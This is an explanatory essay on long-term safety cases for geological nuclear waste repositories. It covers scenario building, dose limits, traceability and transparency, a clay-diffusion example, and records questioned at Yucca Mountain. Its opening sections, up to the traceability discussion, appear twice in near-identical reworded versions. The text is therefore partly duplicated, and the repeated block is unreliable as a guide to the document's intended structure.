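# Safety cases for long-lived hazards: geological repositories, traceable reasoning and the comparison with AI

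## What a long-term safety case is and what traceability means

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of a hazardous installation writes it, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms work under safety cases, and in the last few years researchers and companies have begun to draft them for the most capable AI models. Safety cases for geological repositories have to cover the longest periods. A geological repository is a set of tunnels several hundred metres underground where a country places its spent nuclear fuel and other long-lived radioactive waste before backfilling and sealing the tunnels. Finland granted the first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository in October 2026.

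After the operator seals the tunnels, the repository enters its post-closure period, when safety no longer depends on anyone running it. The standard short account of what a safety case must then achieve is *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013), a brochure from the Nuclear Energy Agency, the body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) through which mostly industrial countries coordinate nuclear work. Safety has to rest on the waste form, the engineered barriers around it and the rock. A barrier is any component that contains the waste or slows its escape. Archives and warning markers may also exist, but the case must not rely on them to keep intruders out for more than a few centuries, because later societies may lose the interest or the means to maintain them.

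### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Engineers mostly learn that a machine is safe by using it. An airline fleet flies millions of hours, and when a part cracks, investigators find out why and the next version has a thicker part. Engineers can't learn this way with a repository. A fifty-year experiment covers one part in twenty thousand of a million-year period, and the slow failures come late in that period, after the canisters have corroded and dissolved material has begun to move through the rock. The people exposed might not know where the contamination came from, and they couldn't report it to the repository's designers.

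Experience at one site also transfers poorly to the next. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2011 requirements (SSR-5) call for site-specific assessments because designers can standardise engineered parts but not the surrounding rock. Even the chosen site stays partly unknown, because drilling enough holes to know it completely would damage the rock that is supposed to keep water away from the waste. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Confidence in the Long-term Safety of Deep Geological Repositories* (1999) states in its abstract that a repository and its surroundings form an open system, which nobody can characterise completely, so nobody can fully describe how it will evolve. Calculating a radiation dose also requires assumptions about the people who receive it, including what they eat and where they get their water, and no science can forecast farming a hundred thousand years ahead.

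A safety case argues that releases will stay small enough to meet the regulator's criteria across the range of developments that science cannot reasonably exclude. The Nuclear Energy Agency states explicitly that the calculated doses are indicators of how well the repository performs and should not be read as forecasts of what people will actually receive. Each case supports a decision about the next step in a project that takes decades, and it has to list what its authors do not yet know and how they plan to find out.

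The Nuclear Energy Agency's working group of regulators and waste organisations was firm in *Regulatory Reviews of Assessments of Deep Geologic Repositories* (2000) that a good calculation cannot make up for a bad site. Safety comes from the quality of the site and the design, and the analysis shows decision makers why they should expect the repository to be safe.

### From British licences to international guides

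The safety case comes from British nuclear licensing. Parliament introduced site licences in 1959, two years after the reactor fire at Windscale, and the standard licence conditions now require the operator to produce and assess safety cases for every stage from design to decommissioning. The operator has to make the argument for safety, and the inspector looks for flaws in it. Britain later applied the approach to oil platforms and military aircraft.

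Repository programmes came to the safety case through calculation. In 1991 the Nuclear Energy Agency, the IAEA and the Commission of the European Communities jointly declared that adequate methods existed for evaluating the long-term effects of a carefully designed disposal system, given enough information from the site. Specialists called such a calculation a safety assessment or, in the United States, a performance assessment, and they produced large ones through the 1990s. In *Safety Case*, a paper on the Nuclear Energy Agency's work, agency staff members Claudio Pescatore and Sylvie Voinis report that peer reviewers preferred a safety case to an assessment alone because a case puts the analysis in the context of a decision and shows a strategy.

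The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) defines a safety case as "a formal compilation of evidence, analyses and arguments" that quantifies and substantiates a claim of safety. Its quantitative part is the safety assessment, which models releases and doses. This vocabulary took about fifteen years to settle. According to the NEA's 2013 brochure, the early impetus came from a 1997 review of ten assessments and the 1999 confidence report. The IAEA made the safety case a requirement for disposal facilities in SSR-5, then published a guide to writing and reviewing one, SSG-23, in 2012. The NEA's 2013 brochure replaced its first, from 2004, partly because several countries had by then written safety cases for actual sites, and partly because modelling had come into better balance with other kinds of evidence.

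### How the authors build a case

A safety case begins with a safety strategy, set before any calculations are done, which fixes how the organisation will manage the project, choose a site and a design, and carry out the assessment. Much of the advice on strategy is to choose a repository whose safety is easy to argue for, with well-understood materials, stable rock, and no ore or oil that might attract drillers. A design choice, such as a long-lasting canister, can also shorten the argument. In the first centuries the waste gives off heat, and heat, water, stress and chemistry interact in ways that are hard to model. If the canister stays whole for several hundred or a few thousand years, those early interactions stop mattering to safety, provided that the analysts understand them well enough to estimate the state of the repository when they end.

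The system description comes next, covering the amount and chemical form of the waste, the engineered barriers, the layout and the rock. These differ widely between programmes. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Lessons Learnt from Ten Performance Assessment Studies* (1997), the smallest spent-fuel study covered 800 tonnes of uranium in a hypothetical Swedish repository. The largest covered 162,000 tonnes from Canadian reactors, in thin titanium containers 500 to 1,000 metres down in granite. Two other studies considered repositories in rock salt, and two assessed Yucca Mountain in Nevada, which consists of dry volcanic tuff.

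Each part of this system has one or more safety functions, which are the jobs it must do for the whole to be safe. A canister contains the waste. A clay buffer around it may delay the arrival of water and filter out fine particles that could carry radioactive atoms. The rock limits the flow of groundwater and keeps its chemistry favourable. Some functions take over from others as time passes. When a canister finally fails, safety depends more on the waste dissolving slowly and on many elements sticking to clay and rock. Because these processes are available from the start, they also provide protection if a canister fails early.

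The next step is to list the features (such as a fracture), events (an earthquake) and processes (corrosion) that could affect the repository, known as FEPs. Analysts either include each entry in the assessment or exclude it for a stated reason, usually that it is very improbable or has very little effect. The Nuclear Energy Agency has kept an international FEP database so that programmes do not have to compile their lists from nothing. According to a meeting record of the NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, a second version with entries from Belgian and Swedish organisations was due in the summer of 2003. A reason for exclusion can be wrong, and because every later calculation omits the excluded entry, the mistake does not show in the results. In its 1997 review, the Nuclear Energy Agency therefore asked assessment groups to document how they had limited their scope and to attach warnings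 to the results.

Safety assessors use the remaining FEPs to construct scenarios, each describing a possible future of the repository for which they will calculate releases and doses. In its 2005 study of a repository in clay, the French waste agency Andra relied on three safety functions: limiting the circulation of water, limiting the release of radioactive atoms from the waste, and delaying and weakening their migration. All three worked in the reference scenario. Andra then postulated failed seals, which weaken the first function, early failure of the containers, which weakens the second, and a borehole drilled into the repository, which weakens the third. In a last scenario, all three failed to some extent. Andra started from the functions and considered what could break them. Other programmes start from outside events, such as a change of climate, and consider what each would do to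 the repository. The Nuclear Energy Agency sees no conflict between the two approaches and notes that programmes often use one to check the other.

Human intrusion fits neither method well, because there is no evidence for assigning probabilities to what drillers will do fifty thousand years from now. Regulators generally handle it by convention, prescribing a simplified intrusion, usually with present-day technology, and asking for an assessment of its consequences.

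Analysts then use models to quantify the scenarios. Detailed models of single processes, such as the corrosion of a canister or the movement of water in a fracture, provide inputs to a simpler model of the whole system, which calculates the release and the dose. Analysts may run the system model with one chosen value for each parameter. They may also assign each uncertain parameter a probability distribution, then run the model many times with randomly drawn values to see how widely the results spread. Most programmes do both, and in either case somebody has to choose the values or the distributions.

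The dose comparison is where the assessment meets the law. National regulators set a dose constraint, a ceiling on the calculated dose to the most exposed people, and many of them start from the recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP). The commission advises 0.3 millisieverts a year for the expected evolution of the repository, about an eighth of the world average from natural sources. For less likely events it advises a ceiling on risk, one in 100,000 a year. The conversion is simple enough to do by hand. The commission puts the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5 per cent per sievert, so the yearly risk from a scenario is approximately

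risk = probability × dose in sieverts × 0.05

A scenario with a one-in-ten chance of applying in a given year and a dose of 1 millisievert would contribute a risk of 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in a million, half of what the commission allows. The commission warns that dose stops being a direct measure of harm after a few generations, because habits, society and perhaps human biology change. Some authors therefore add measures that don't depend on a hypothetical farmer, such as the radiotoxicity that leaves the rock each year compared with the amount the region's groundwater carries naturally.

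Uncertainty runs through all of these steps. Specialists usually classify it by whether it enters through the choice of scenarios, the models or the data. Analysts have well-established ways of dealing with it. They can show that it makes no difference to safety, calculate across its whole range, bound it with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, rule out the doubtful event as too unlikely or too harmless, or adopt an agreed convention, as with intrusion. Pessimistic assumptions are the popular choice, but a reader may take a very pessimistic one as a sign that the analysts did not know the real value. Some supposedly safe assumptions also turn out not to be pessimistic. Reviewers in several countries reported in the agency's 2000 survey that they had found modelling assumptions that might understate the hazard.

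Supporting arguments address what calculation cannot. The best known are natural analogues. Uranium ore bodies that have stayed in place underground over geological time suggest that deep rock can hold such material, and old bentonite deposits suggest that a clay buffer can last. Analogues make these claims more plausible but seldom supply numbers, and the 1997 review found few cases in which an assessment had used analogue data directly.

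Safety engineers in other industries often set out such reasoning in a form called claims-arguments-evidence, in which each claim links to its evidence through a stated argument. The German work on the Gorleben salt dome fits this form. The claim is that the inside of the dome will keep water away from waste. One argument is that water has not got in so far. The evidence is the composition of tiny brine and gas inclusions and the profile of bromine through the salt, from which geologists concluded that the inner salt had met no outside water for more than 200 million years. Another argument is that salt creeps and closes its own cracks, and the evidence includes a ninety-year-old mine tunnel in which the damaged zone had begun to seal itself. Setting out the reasoning this way makes its weakest step easy to find. The bromine profile is evidence only about the undisturbed dome, so the case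 needs a separate argument that the dome will still keep water out once it contains tunnels and hot waste.

A safety case ends with a statement of confidence, setting out why its developers think the project should go on and what remains open. The Nuclear Energy Agency sensibly cautions that this statement cannot assume anything about how confident its readers are. A country typically asks for a new or updated case before construction, before the first waste is placed underground and before closure, and each version has to include what was learned in the previous stage. Developers can also reverse earlier steps, in the extreme by retrieving waste already underground.

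### Traceability and transparency

A case of this size consists of many reports, written over decades by people most of whom will have retired before the last licence is granted. Whether an outsider can check it depends on two properties that are easily confused.

In 1997, the Nuclear Energy Agency's working group defined traceability as an unambiguous and complete record of the decisions, assumptions, models and data behind a given set of results. A complete record should show who made each decision, when and on what basis, how it was put into effect, and which versions of the computer codes and data sets were used. The group proposed as a test that an independent team should be able to reproduce the analysis, or selected parts of it. It thought full traceability was achievable in principle, though it would take a lot of time and money, and was willing to accept something looser in preliminary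 studies as long as the key decisions were recorded and supported.

An assessment is transparent when its readers can clearly understand, to their own satisfaction, what the authors did, what the results were and why. Transparency therefore depends on the audience, and a report that is clear to a regulator may be opaque to a villager who lives above the site.

A safety case can be traceable without being easy to understand, and the reverse is also true. An archive might hold every input file, code version and signed form, so that a patient auditor could rerun any calculation, but contain no explanation of why one radioactive element dominates the dose while another never reaches the surface. A member of the public, or even a regulator, would learn little from it. Another safety case might be an eighty-page summary with diagrams of each barrier and a plain account of why the clay holds everything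 back, but cite an internal memorandum that nobody can find for the one number on which the account depends. Everyone could follow that argument, but nobody could check it. I think most reviewers would agree that the second kind is more dangerous in public debate, because it persuades people.

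## What a long-term safety case is and what traceability means

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The operator of a hazardous installation writes it, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms operate under safety cases, and in the last few years researchers and companies have begun to draft them for the most capable AI models. Safety cases for geological repositories have to cover the longest periods of any. These repositories are tunnels several hundred metres underground where a country places its spent nuclear fuel and other long-lived radioactive waste before backfilling and sealing the tunnels. Finland granted the first operating licence for a spent-fuel repository in October 2026.

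Once the operator has sealed the tunnels, the repository enters its post-closure period, when safety no longer depends on anyone running it. *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) is a standard short account of what a safety case must then achieve. It is a brochure from the Nuclear Energy Agency, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agency through which mostly industrial countries coordinate nuclear work. Safety has to rest on the waste form, the engineered barriers around it and the rock. A barrier is any component that contains the waste or slows its escape. Archives and warning markers may also exist, but the case must not rely on them to keep intruders out for more than a few centuries, because later societies may lose the interest or the means to maintain them.

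### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Engineers mostly learn that a machine is safe by using it. When a part cracks in an airline fleet that flies millions of hours, investigators find out why, and the next version has a thicker part. Engineers can't learn that a repository is safe this way. A fifty-year experiment covers one part in twenty thousand of a million-year period, and the slow failures come late in that period, after the canisters have corroded and dissolved material has begun to move slowly through the rock. The people exposed might not know where the contamination came from or have any way to tell the repository's designers.

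Experience at one site also transfers poorly to the next. In its 2011 requirements, SSR-5, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) requires site-specific assessments because designers can standardise engineered parts but not the surrounding rock. Even the chosen site stays partly unknown, because drilling enough holes to know it completely would damage the rock that has to keep water away from the waste. More generally, the abstract of the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Confidence in the Long-term Safety of Deep Geological Repositories* (1999) states that a repository and its surroundings form an open system, which nobody can characterise completely, so nobody can fully describe how it will evolve. Calculating a radiation dose also requires assumptions about the people who receive it, including their diet and use of a well, and no science can forecast farming a hundred thousand years ahead.

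A safety case is an argument that a repository's releases will stay small enough to meet the regulator's criteria across the range of developments that science cannot reasonably exclude. The Nuclear Energy Agency states that the calculated doses are indicators of how well the repository performs, not forecasts of what people will actually receive. Each case supports a decision about the next step in a project that takes decades, and it has to list the open questions and the plans for answering them.

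In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Regulatory Reviews of Assessments of Deep Geologic Repositories* (2000), a working group of regulators and waste organisations was firm that a good calculation cannot make a bad site safe. Safety comes from the quality of the site and the design, and the analysis shows decision makers why they should expect it.

### From British licences to international guides

The method comes from British nuclear licensing. Parliament introduced site licences in 1959, two years after the reactor fire at Windscale, and the standard conditions of a British licence now require the operator to produce and assess safety cases for every stage from design to decommissioning. The operator has to make the argument, and the inspector looks for flaws in it. Britain later extended the approach to oil platforms and military aircraft.

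Repository programmes came to the safety case through calculation. In 1991 the Nuclear Energy Agency, the IAEA and the Commission of the European Communities jointly declared that methods existed for evaluating the long-term effects of a carefully designed disposal system, given enough information from the actual site. Specialists called such a calculation a safety assessment or, in the United States, a performance assessment, and produced large ones through the 1990s. Claudio Pescatore and Sylvie Voinis, both Nuclear Energy Agency staff, report in *Safety Case*, a paper on the agency's work, that peer reviewers preferred a safety case to an assessment alone because a case puts the analysis in the context of a decision and shows a strategy.

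The change of vocabulary took about fifteen years to settle. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's 2013 brochure, the early impetus came from a 1997 review of ten assessments and the 1999 confidence report. The agency published its first brochure in 2004. The IAEA wrote the safety case into SSR-5 and then, in 2012, published SSG-23, a guide to preparing and reviewing one. The 2013 brochure replaced the 2004 one, partly because several countries had by then written cases for specific sites, and partly because modelling was better balanced with other kinds of evidence. The agency defines a safety case as "a formal compilation of evidence, analyses and arguments" that quantifies and substantiates the claim of safety. The safety assessment, which models releases and doses, is its quantitative part.

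### How the authors build a case

Work on a safety case begins, before any calculations, with a safety strategy that sets out how the organisation will manage the project, choose a site and a design, and carry out the assessment. Much of the advice on strategy is to choose a repository whose safety is easier to argue for, with well-understood materials, stable rock and no scarce minerals that might attract drillers. A long-lived canister can also simplify the argument. In the first centuries the waste gives off heat, and heat, water, stress and chemistry interact in ways that are hard to model. If the canister stays intact for several hundred or a few thousand years, those early interactions stop mattering to safety, provided that the analysts understand them well enough to estimate the state of the repository when they end.

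The system description comes next and covers the amount and chemical form of the waste, the engineered barriers, the layout and the rock. These vary widely between programmes. In the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Lessons Learnt from Ten Performance Assessment Studies* (1997), the smallest spent-fuel study covered 800 tonnes of uranium in a hypothetical Swedish repository. The largest covered 162,000 tonnes from Canadian reactors, held in thin titanium containers 500 to 1,000 metres down in granite. Two others dealt with rock salt, and two with the dry volcanic tuff of Yucca Mountain in Nevada.

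The safety case assigns each part of this system one or more safety functions, which are the jobs that part must do for the whole to be safe. A canister contains the waste. A clay buffer around it may delay the arrival of water and filter out fine particles that could carry radioactive atoms. The rock limits the flow of groundwater and keeps its chemistry favourable. Different functions take over as time passes. When a canister fails, safety depends more on the waste dissolving slowly and on many elements sticking to clay and rock. These processes are available from the start, so they also provide protection if the canister fails early.

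Analysts then list the features (such as a fracture), events (such as an earthquake) and processes (such as corrosion) that could affect the repository, together called FEPs. They either include each FEP in the assessment or exclude it for a stated reason, usually that it is very improbable or has very little effect. The Nuclear Energy Agency has kept an international FEP database so that programmes need not build their lists from scratch. A meeting record of the NRC, the United States nuclear regulator, mentions a second version due in the summer of 2003 with data from Belgian and Swedish organisations. A reason for exclusion can be wrong, and later calculations will not show the mistake. The Nuclear Energy Agency's 1997 review therefore asked assessment groups to document how they had limited their scope and to attach caveats to the results.

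The team preparing the safety case uses the remaining FEPs to construct scenarios. Each scenario describes a possible future of the repository, for which the team will calculate releases and doses. The French waste agency Andra's 2005 study of a repository in clay is an example. It relied on three safety functions: limiting the circulation of water, limiting the release of radioactive atoms from the waste, and delaying and weakening their migration. All three worked in the reference scenario. Andra then considered failed seals, which let more water circulate; early failure of the containers, which lets the waste out sooner; and a borehole, which gives the escaping atoms a shorter path. In a last scenario, all three functions failed to some extent. Andra started from the functions and asked what could break them. Other programmes start from outside events, such as a change of climate, and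 ask what each would do to the repository. The Nuclear Energy Agency considers the two approaches compatible and notes that programmes often use one to check the other.

Human intrusion fits neither method well, because no evidence supports assigning a probability to what drillers will do fifty thousand years from now. Regulators generally handle it by convention, prescribing a simplified intrusion and asking for an assessment of its consequences.

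Analysts use models to quantify the scenarios. Detailed models of single processes, such as the corrosion of a canister or the movement of water in a fracture, supply inputs to a simpler model of the whole system, which calculates the release and the dose. Analysts may run the system model with one chosen value for each parameter. They may also describe each uncertain parameter by a probability distribution, run the model many times with values drawn at random from the distributions, and see how widely the results vary. Programmes often do both, and in either case someone has to choose the values or the distributions.

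The dose comparison is where the assessment meets the law. National regulators set a dose constraint, a ceiling on the calculated dose to the most exposed people, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends values to them. It advises 0.3 millisieverts a year for the expected evolution of the repository, about an eighth of the world average from natural sources. For less likely events it advises a ceiling on risk, one in 100,000 a year. The conversion is simple enough to do by hand. The commission puts the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5 per cent per sievert, so the yearly risk from a scenario is approximately

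risk = probability × dose in sieverts × 0.05

A scenario with a one-in-ten chance of applying in a given year and a dose of 1 millisievert would contribute a risk of 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05, or 5 in a million, half of what the commission allows. The commission warns that dose is no longer directly connected to harm after a few generations, because society and human habits change. For this reason, some authors add measures that don't require assumptions about a hypothetical farmer, such as the radiotoxicity that leaves the rock each year compared with what the region's groundwater carries naturally.

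All of these steps involve uncertainty, which specialists usually classify by whether it enters through the choice of scenarios, the models or the data. Analysts have well-established ways of dealing with it. They can show that an uncertainty makes no difference to safety, calculate across its whole range, or bound it with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They can also rule out the doubtful event as too unlikely or too harmless, or adopt an agreed convention, as with intrusion. Pessimistic assumptions are convenient, but a reader may take a very pessimistic one as a sign that the analysts did not know the real value. The assumptions are also not always as pessimistic as they should be. According to the agency's 2000 survey, reviewers in several countries had objected to modelling assumptions that might understate the hazard.

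Supporting arguments provide evidence that calculations cannot. The best known are natural analogues. Uranium ore bodies that have stayed in place underground for geological ages suggest that deep rock can hold such material, and old bentonite deposits suggest that a buffer of that clay can last. Analogues make these claims more plausible but seldom supply numbers, and the 1997 review found few cases in which an assessment had used analogue data directly.

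Safety engineers in other industries often set out such reasoning as claims-arguments-evidence, in which a stated argument links each claim to its evidence. The German work on the Gorleben salt dome fits that form. The claim is that the inside of the dome will keep water away from waste. One argument is that water has not got in so far. The evidence is the composition of small brine and gas inclusions and the bromine profile through the salt, from which geologists concluded that the inner salt had met no outside water for more than 200 million years. Another argument is that salt creeps and closes its own cracks, and the evidence includes a study of the damaged rock around a ninety-year-old mine tunnel. This layout makes it easy to see that the weak point is the step from an undisturbed dome to one with tunnels and hot waste in it, which needs its own argument. The geologists had a partial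 one from salt that ancient basalt had intruded, where high temperatures had done little harm.

A safety case ends with a statement of confidence, which explains why its authors think the project should continue and what remains open. The Nuclear Energy Agency sensibly cautions that the authors cannot presume anything about their readers' confidence. A country typically asks for a new or updated case before construction, before the first waste goes underground and before closure, and each version has to include what was learned in the previous stage. Earlier decisions can also still be reversed, even to the point of retrieving waste already underground.

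### Traceability and transparency

A safety case of this size fills many reports, and most of the people who wrote the first ones will have retired before the last licence is granted. Whether an outsider can check the case depends on two properties that are easy to confuse.

The Nuclear Energy Agency's working group defined traceability in 1997 as an unambiguous and complete record of the decisions, assumptions, models and data behind a given set of results. The record should show who made each decision, when and on what basis, how they put it into effect, and which versions of the computer codes and data sets they used. As a test, the group proposed that an independent team should be able to reproduce all or selected parts of the analysis. It thought full traceability was achievable in principle but would take a lot of time and money, and it was willing to accept looser traceability in preliminary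 studies as long as the key decisions were recorded and supported.

An assessment is transparent when its readers can clearly understand, to their own satisfaction, what the assessors did, what results they got and why. Transparency depends on the audience, so a report that is clear to a regulator may be unclear to somebody who lives above the site.

A safety case can be traceable but hard to understand, or clear but impossible to check. An archive might hold every input file, code version and signed form, so that an auditor could rerun any calculation, yet never explain why one radioactive element dominates the dose while another never reaches the surface. A regulator or member of the public would learn little from it. An eighty-page summary might include a diagram of each barrier and explain plainly why the clay holds everything back, but depend on one number whose footnote cites an internal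 memorandum that nobody can find. In a public debate the summary is the more dangerous document, because it persuades people who have no means of noticing the gap.

### How regulators came to expect it

The 1997 definition came from IPAG, a working group of ten organisations, including regulators. Each organisation submitted a recent assessment and filled in a questionnaire, and the group compared the answers. Its guidance on transparency had nine points. One was that authors should show intermediate results, including those for hazardous elements such as plutonium that contribute little to the final dose, since a reader who sees only the dose cannot tell what the barriers held back. Another was that authors should identify their own weak points. The group also drew up a list of elements that a safety assessment report should contain, though the summary gives the number as eighteen and the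 body lists only fourteen.

In the second round, the Nuclear Energy Agency asked people who had written or reviewed assessments how the reviews had gone. Seventeen organisations answered, covering ten assessments, and for seven of these the agency heard from both the regulator and the implementer, the organisation that builds the repository. All of them agreed that an assessment prepared for licensing has to be traceable, reproducible and open to the public. Implementers had put more effort into making their work traceable, but many regulators still had trouble following the results and logic. Every participating regulator had also done its own calculations, ranging from order-of-magnitude checks to complete independent models, and a regulator can hardly recalculate a result whose inputs it cannot find. Because the survey relies on the parties' own accounts, it cannot show how much of the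 trouble came from the records and how much from reviewers seeing an unfamiliar structure for the first time. The agency blamed both, and recommended that implementers keep their methods and document layout stable between versions.

Twenty organisations took part in the third round, by which time the subject had become confidence itself. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Establishing and Communicating Confidence in the Safety of Deep Geologic Disposal* (2002) documents that round. Pescatore and Voinis list the arguments the organisations gave for trusting an assessment, which include formal techniques for tracking data and an auditable framework, as well as natural analogues and peer review. Tracing had thus become one of the reasons for believing a result. Their account of the agency's peer reviews is less favourable and describes plenty of detail but little rationale for the choices. By 2013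 the agency was calling the traceability of data indispensable to readers who want to judge a case for themselves. All of this is advice, and only national law and national regulators can make it binding.

Regulators and their technical advisers from eight European countries jointly set out their view in the *Report on the European Pilot Study on the Regulatory Review* (2016). They divide a project into six phases and state what the implementer should show in each.

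| Phase | What regulators look for |
|---|---|
| Concept | A safety strategy, possible sites and designs, preliminary assessments |
| Siting | Characterised sites, and a case strong enough to support a preference |
| Reference design | A final design fitted to the site, and the case behind an application to build |
| Construction | Proof that the builders built what the case describes; an approach to operation and a concept for closure |
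| Operation | An application to close and seal the facility, with plans for later monitoring |
| Post-closure | Evidence that the closure met the requirements, and a firm monitoring plan |

Across all six, they want a management system that includes record keeping in place from the start, and they recommend targeted audits of the implementer's work. They expect each version of the case to be consistent with earlier ones. They also concede that the information needed for a full demonstration of long-term safety may not be complete until closure, so a regulator who licenses construction or operation may have to rule on an incomplete case.

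### One number: diffusion through clay

One parameter, the diffusion coefficient D, illustrates what a reviewer has to be able to follow. In a good clay, water hardly moves, and dissolved atoms travel by diffusion, the random jostling that spreads ink through a still glass of water. They take roughly L²/D to cross a layer of thickness L, where D measures how fast they spread. In an illustrative case that describes no real site, with 50 metres of clay and a D of 10⁻¹¹ square metres per second, the crossing time is 2,500 / 10⁻¹¹ = 2.5 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 8 million years. If D is ten times larger, the time falls to 0.8 million years.

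L²/D gives a time scale, not an arrival date. In the textbook case, the concentration stays constant on one side of the clay, the water on the other side is clean, and nothing sticks to the clay or decays. The release then reaches half its final rate after about 0.14 × L²/D, which is 1.1 million years for the smaller D and 110,000 for the larger. After 100,000 years, the calculated release is practically zero with the smaller D and more than two fifths of the final rate with the larger. The final rate is proportional to D, so it is also ten times higher with the larger D. Iodine-129 has a half-life of about 16 million years, so decay reduces its release very little in either case. Plutonium sticks to clay and moves far more slowly, but how strongly it sticks is another measured value with its own trail of evidence.

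Suppose that the laboratory measured D on a disc one centimetre thick. Diffusion across it takes about 10⁷ seconds, or four months, so the analyst who applies the result to 50 metres stretches the distance 5,000 times and the duration 25 million times. To trust the value, a reviewer needs at least these records:

- The sample: which borehole and depth it came from, how the laboratory stored it, whether it had dried or cracked, and whether the test ran along the layers of the clay or across them, since atoms usually move faster along them.
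- The laboratory and its method, with the raw readings, the number of repeats, and any runs that the staff discarded and why.
- The temperature of the test. Water molecules diffuse about one and a half times as fast at 25 °C as at 10 °C, and waste heats the clay around it.
- The scaling: how the analysts got from a centimetre to the whole formation, and what they assumed about faults and sandy layers that the disc could not contain.
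- The person who chose the value, the date, the range from which that person chose it, and the name of whoever checked the choice.
- The input file and code version that carried the number into the dose calculation, so that the reviewer can see that the value in the file is the value in the report.

Geologists can sometimes check the scaling against natural isotope profiles that slow movement has shaped over very long times in a clay's pore water. They can estimate D for the whole formation from such a profile. If the profile gives 10⁻¹¹ and laboratory tests give 10⁻¹⁰, somebody has to decide which value to use in the model, and the reviewer needs that person's reasons in writing.

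## Yucca Mountain, United States: a licence application whose records were questioned

The United States Department of Energy planned a repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and by March 2005 it had been estimating the site's net infiltration for about twenty years. Net infiltration is the amount of rain, a few millimetres a year at this site, that soaks past the plant roots into the rock. That month the department announced that one of the scientists responsible for the estimates might have invented part of the paperwork. It then paid for a new model, while maintaining that the old one had given sound results.

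### The site and its dose limits

Most repository programmes plan to put their waste below the water table, in rock where groundwater hardly moves, but the American design put it above. Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic tuff northwest of Las Vegas, and the tunnels would run about 300 metres below the surface and roughly as far above the water table. The Department of Energy, in its *Evaluation of Technical Impact on the Yucca Mountain Project Technical Basis* (2006), traced the idea to the hydrologist I. J. Winograd, who proposed in 1974 that the thick, dry rock above a desert water table could isolate waste. Little rain falls on the mountain, and most of it evaporates, runs off or is taken up by plants.

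Congress set up the search for a site in 1982 and in 1987 told the department to study only Yucca Mountain. In 2002 the energy secretary recommended the site, and Congress approved it over Nevada's objection. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) would set the dose limits, the department would apply for a licence, and the NRC would decide whether to grant it.

The EPA's standard of June 2001 limited the radiation dose to 0.15 millisieverts a year for 10,000 years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *EPA’s Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, the limit applied to a "reasonably maximally exposed individual", in effect a hypothetical resident of the valley to the south who drinks contaminated well water. A separate limit protected the groundwater itself. Nevada and several environmental groups sued over the 10,000-year cutoff. Congress had told the EPA to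 follow the advice of the National Academy of Sciences, whose 1995 report had recommended a limit that applied at the time of highest risk, however late that came. On 9 July 2004 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the standard to the extent that it stopped at 10,000 years (Borchardt, 2008, *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years*). The EPA points out that the court did not find the limits themselves too weak.

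The cut-off mattered at this site because the design relied on waste packages with an outer layer of corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, which the department expected to last well beyond 10,000 years. The limit would have lapsed before most of the waste could escape. The EPA (2008) kept the limit of 0.15 millisieverts a year for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 1 millisievert a year from then until a million years. The NRC adopted both in *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009). The early limit is half of what the ICRP advises for a repository's expected evolution, and the later one is more than three times what it advises.

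### From rainfall to dose

The department called its calculation the total system performance assessment. *Overview of US Department of Energy Total System Performance Assessment* (Van Luik and Levich, 2004) describes it as a set of numerical models built on measurements from the surface, the underground workings and the laboratory. The models were linked in sequence, starting with a model of the weather.

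1. Analysts chose three climates for the next 10,000 years: the present one, a wetter monsoon climate and a cooler, wetter glacial-transition climate. Towns that have such weather today, such as Nogales in Arizona for the monsoon, stood in for the future.
2. An infiltration model divided the ground into cells 30 metres across and kept a daily account of water in each, subtracting run-off, evaporation and uptake by plants from the rain and snow. The remainder went into the rock. Nearly all of it entered through thin soil on ridges and slopes, since deep soil holds water until plants use it.
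3. A flow model took the resulting map as its upper boundary and followed the water down through layers of tuff and along fractures to the tunnels.
4. Other models calculated how much of that water would drip into the tunnels, how the packages would corrode, and how fast the waste would dissolve.
5. Transport models carried the dissolved atoms down to the water table and south with the groundwater.
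6. A biosphere model turned the concentration in a well into a dose.

A small team at the United States Geological Survey, a federal science agency under contract to the department, was responsible for the infiltration work. In June 2000 the team delivered nine maps, with a low, a middle and a high estimate for each climate. For the present climate, the middle case had 188.5 millimetres of precipitation a year and 3.6 millimetres of infiltration. Because infiltration was calculated as the small difference between large quantities, the result was very sensitive to error. If the model overstated the yearly losses of 185 millimetres by 2 per cent, the true infiltration would be about twice the calculated value.

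### What the regulator wanted to trace

The NRC's *Yucca Mountain Review Plan* (NUREG-1804, 2003) set out how staff should judge an application. The review of safety after closure was organised around 14 "model abstractions", the simplified models that feed the system calculation. Reviewers were to check whether the department had described each part of the system adequately, fitted the models together consistently and had enough data, how it had treated uncertainty in the data and the models, and whether the output agreed with independent evidence. The descriptions and technical bases had to give transparent and traceable support for each abstraction. Staff had already added criteria for both qualities to the NRC's earlier *Issue Resolution Status Report*. The NRC also had its own computer model of the repository, described in *Tools and Guidance for Independently Evaluating the Safety*,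 but a second model cannot show where the applicant's inputs came from.

At Yucca Mountain, quality assurance procedures required people to make records while they worked. Scientists had to enter data in a central database, where each set got a tracking number. They also had to keep scientific notebooks, and to test and register any program before using it for licensing work. Anyone who noticed a problem was supposed to file a condition report, which a manager had to resolve. If a project skips these steps, somebody has to reconstruct how the work was done later from memory and old files.

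Quality assurance certifies where a number came from, not whether it is right. For example, one of the Survey's scientists wrote in a May 1999 email that a colleague sometimes simply assumed that water moved down at 0.1 millimetres a year everywhere, and that the project accepted his results in full because the model was traceable.

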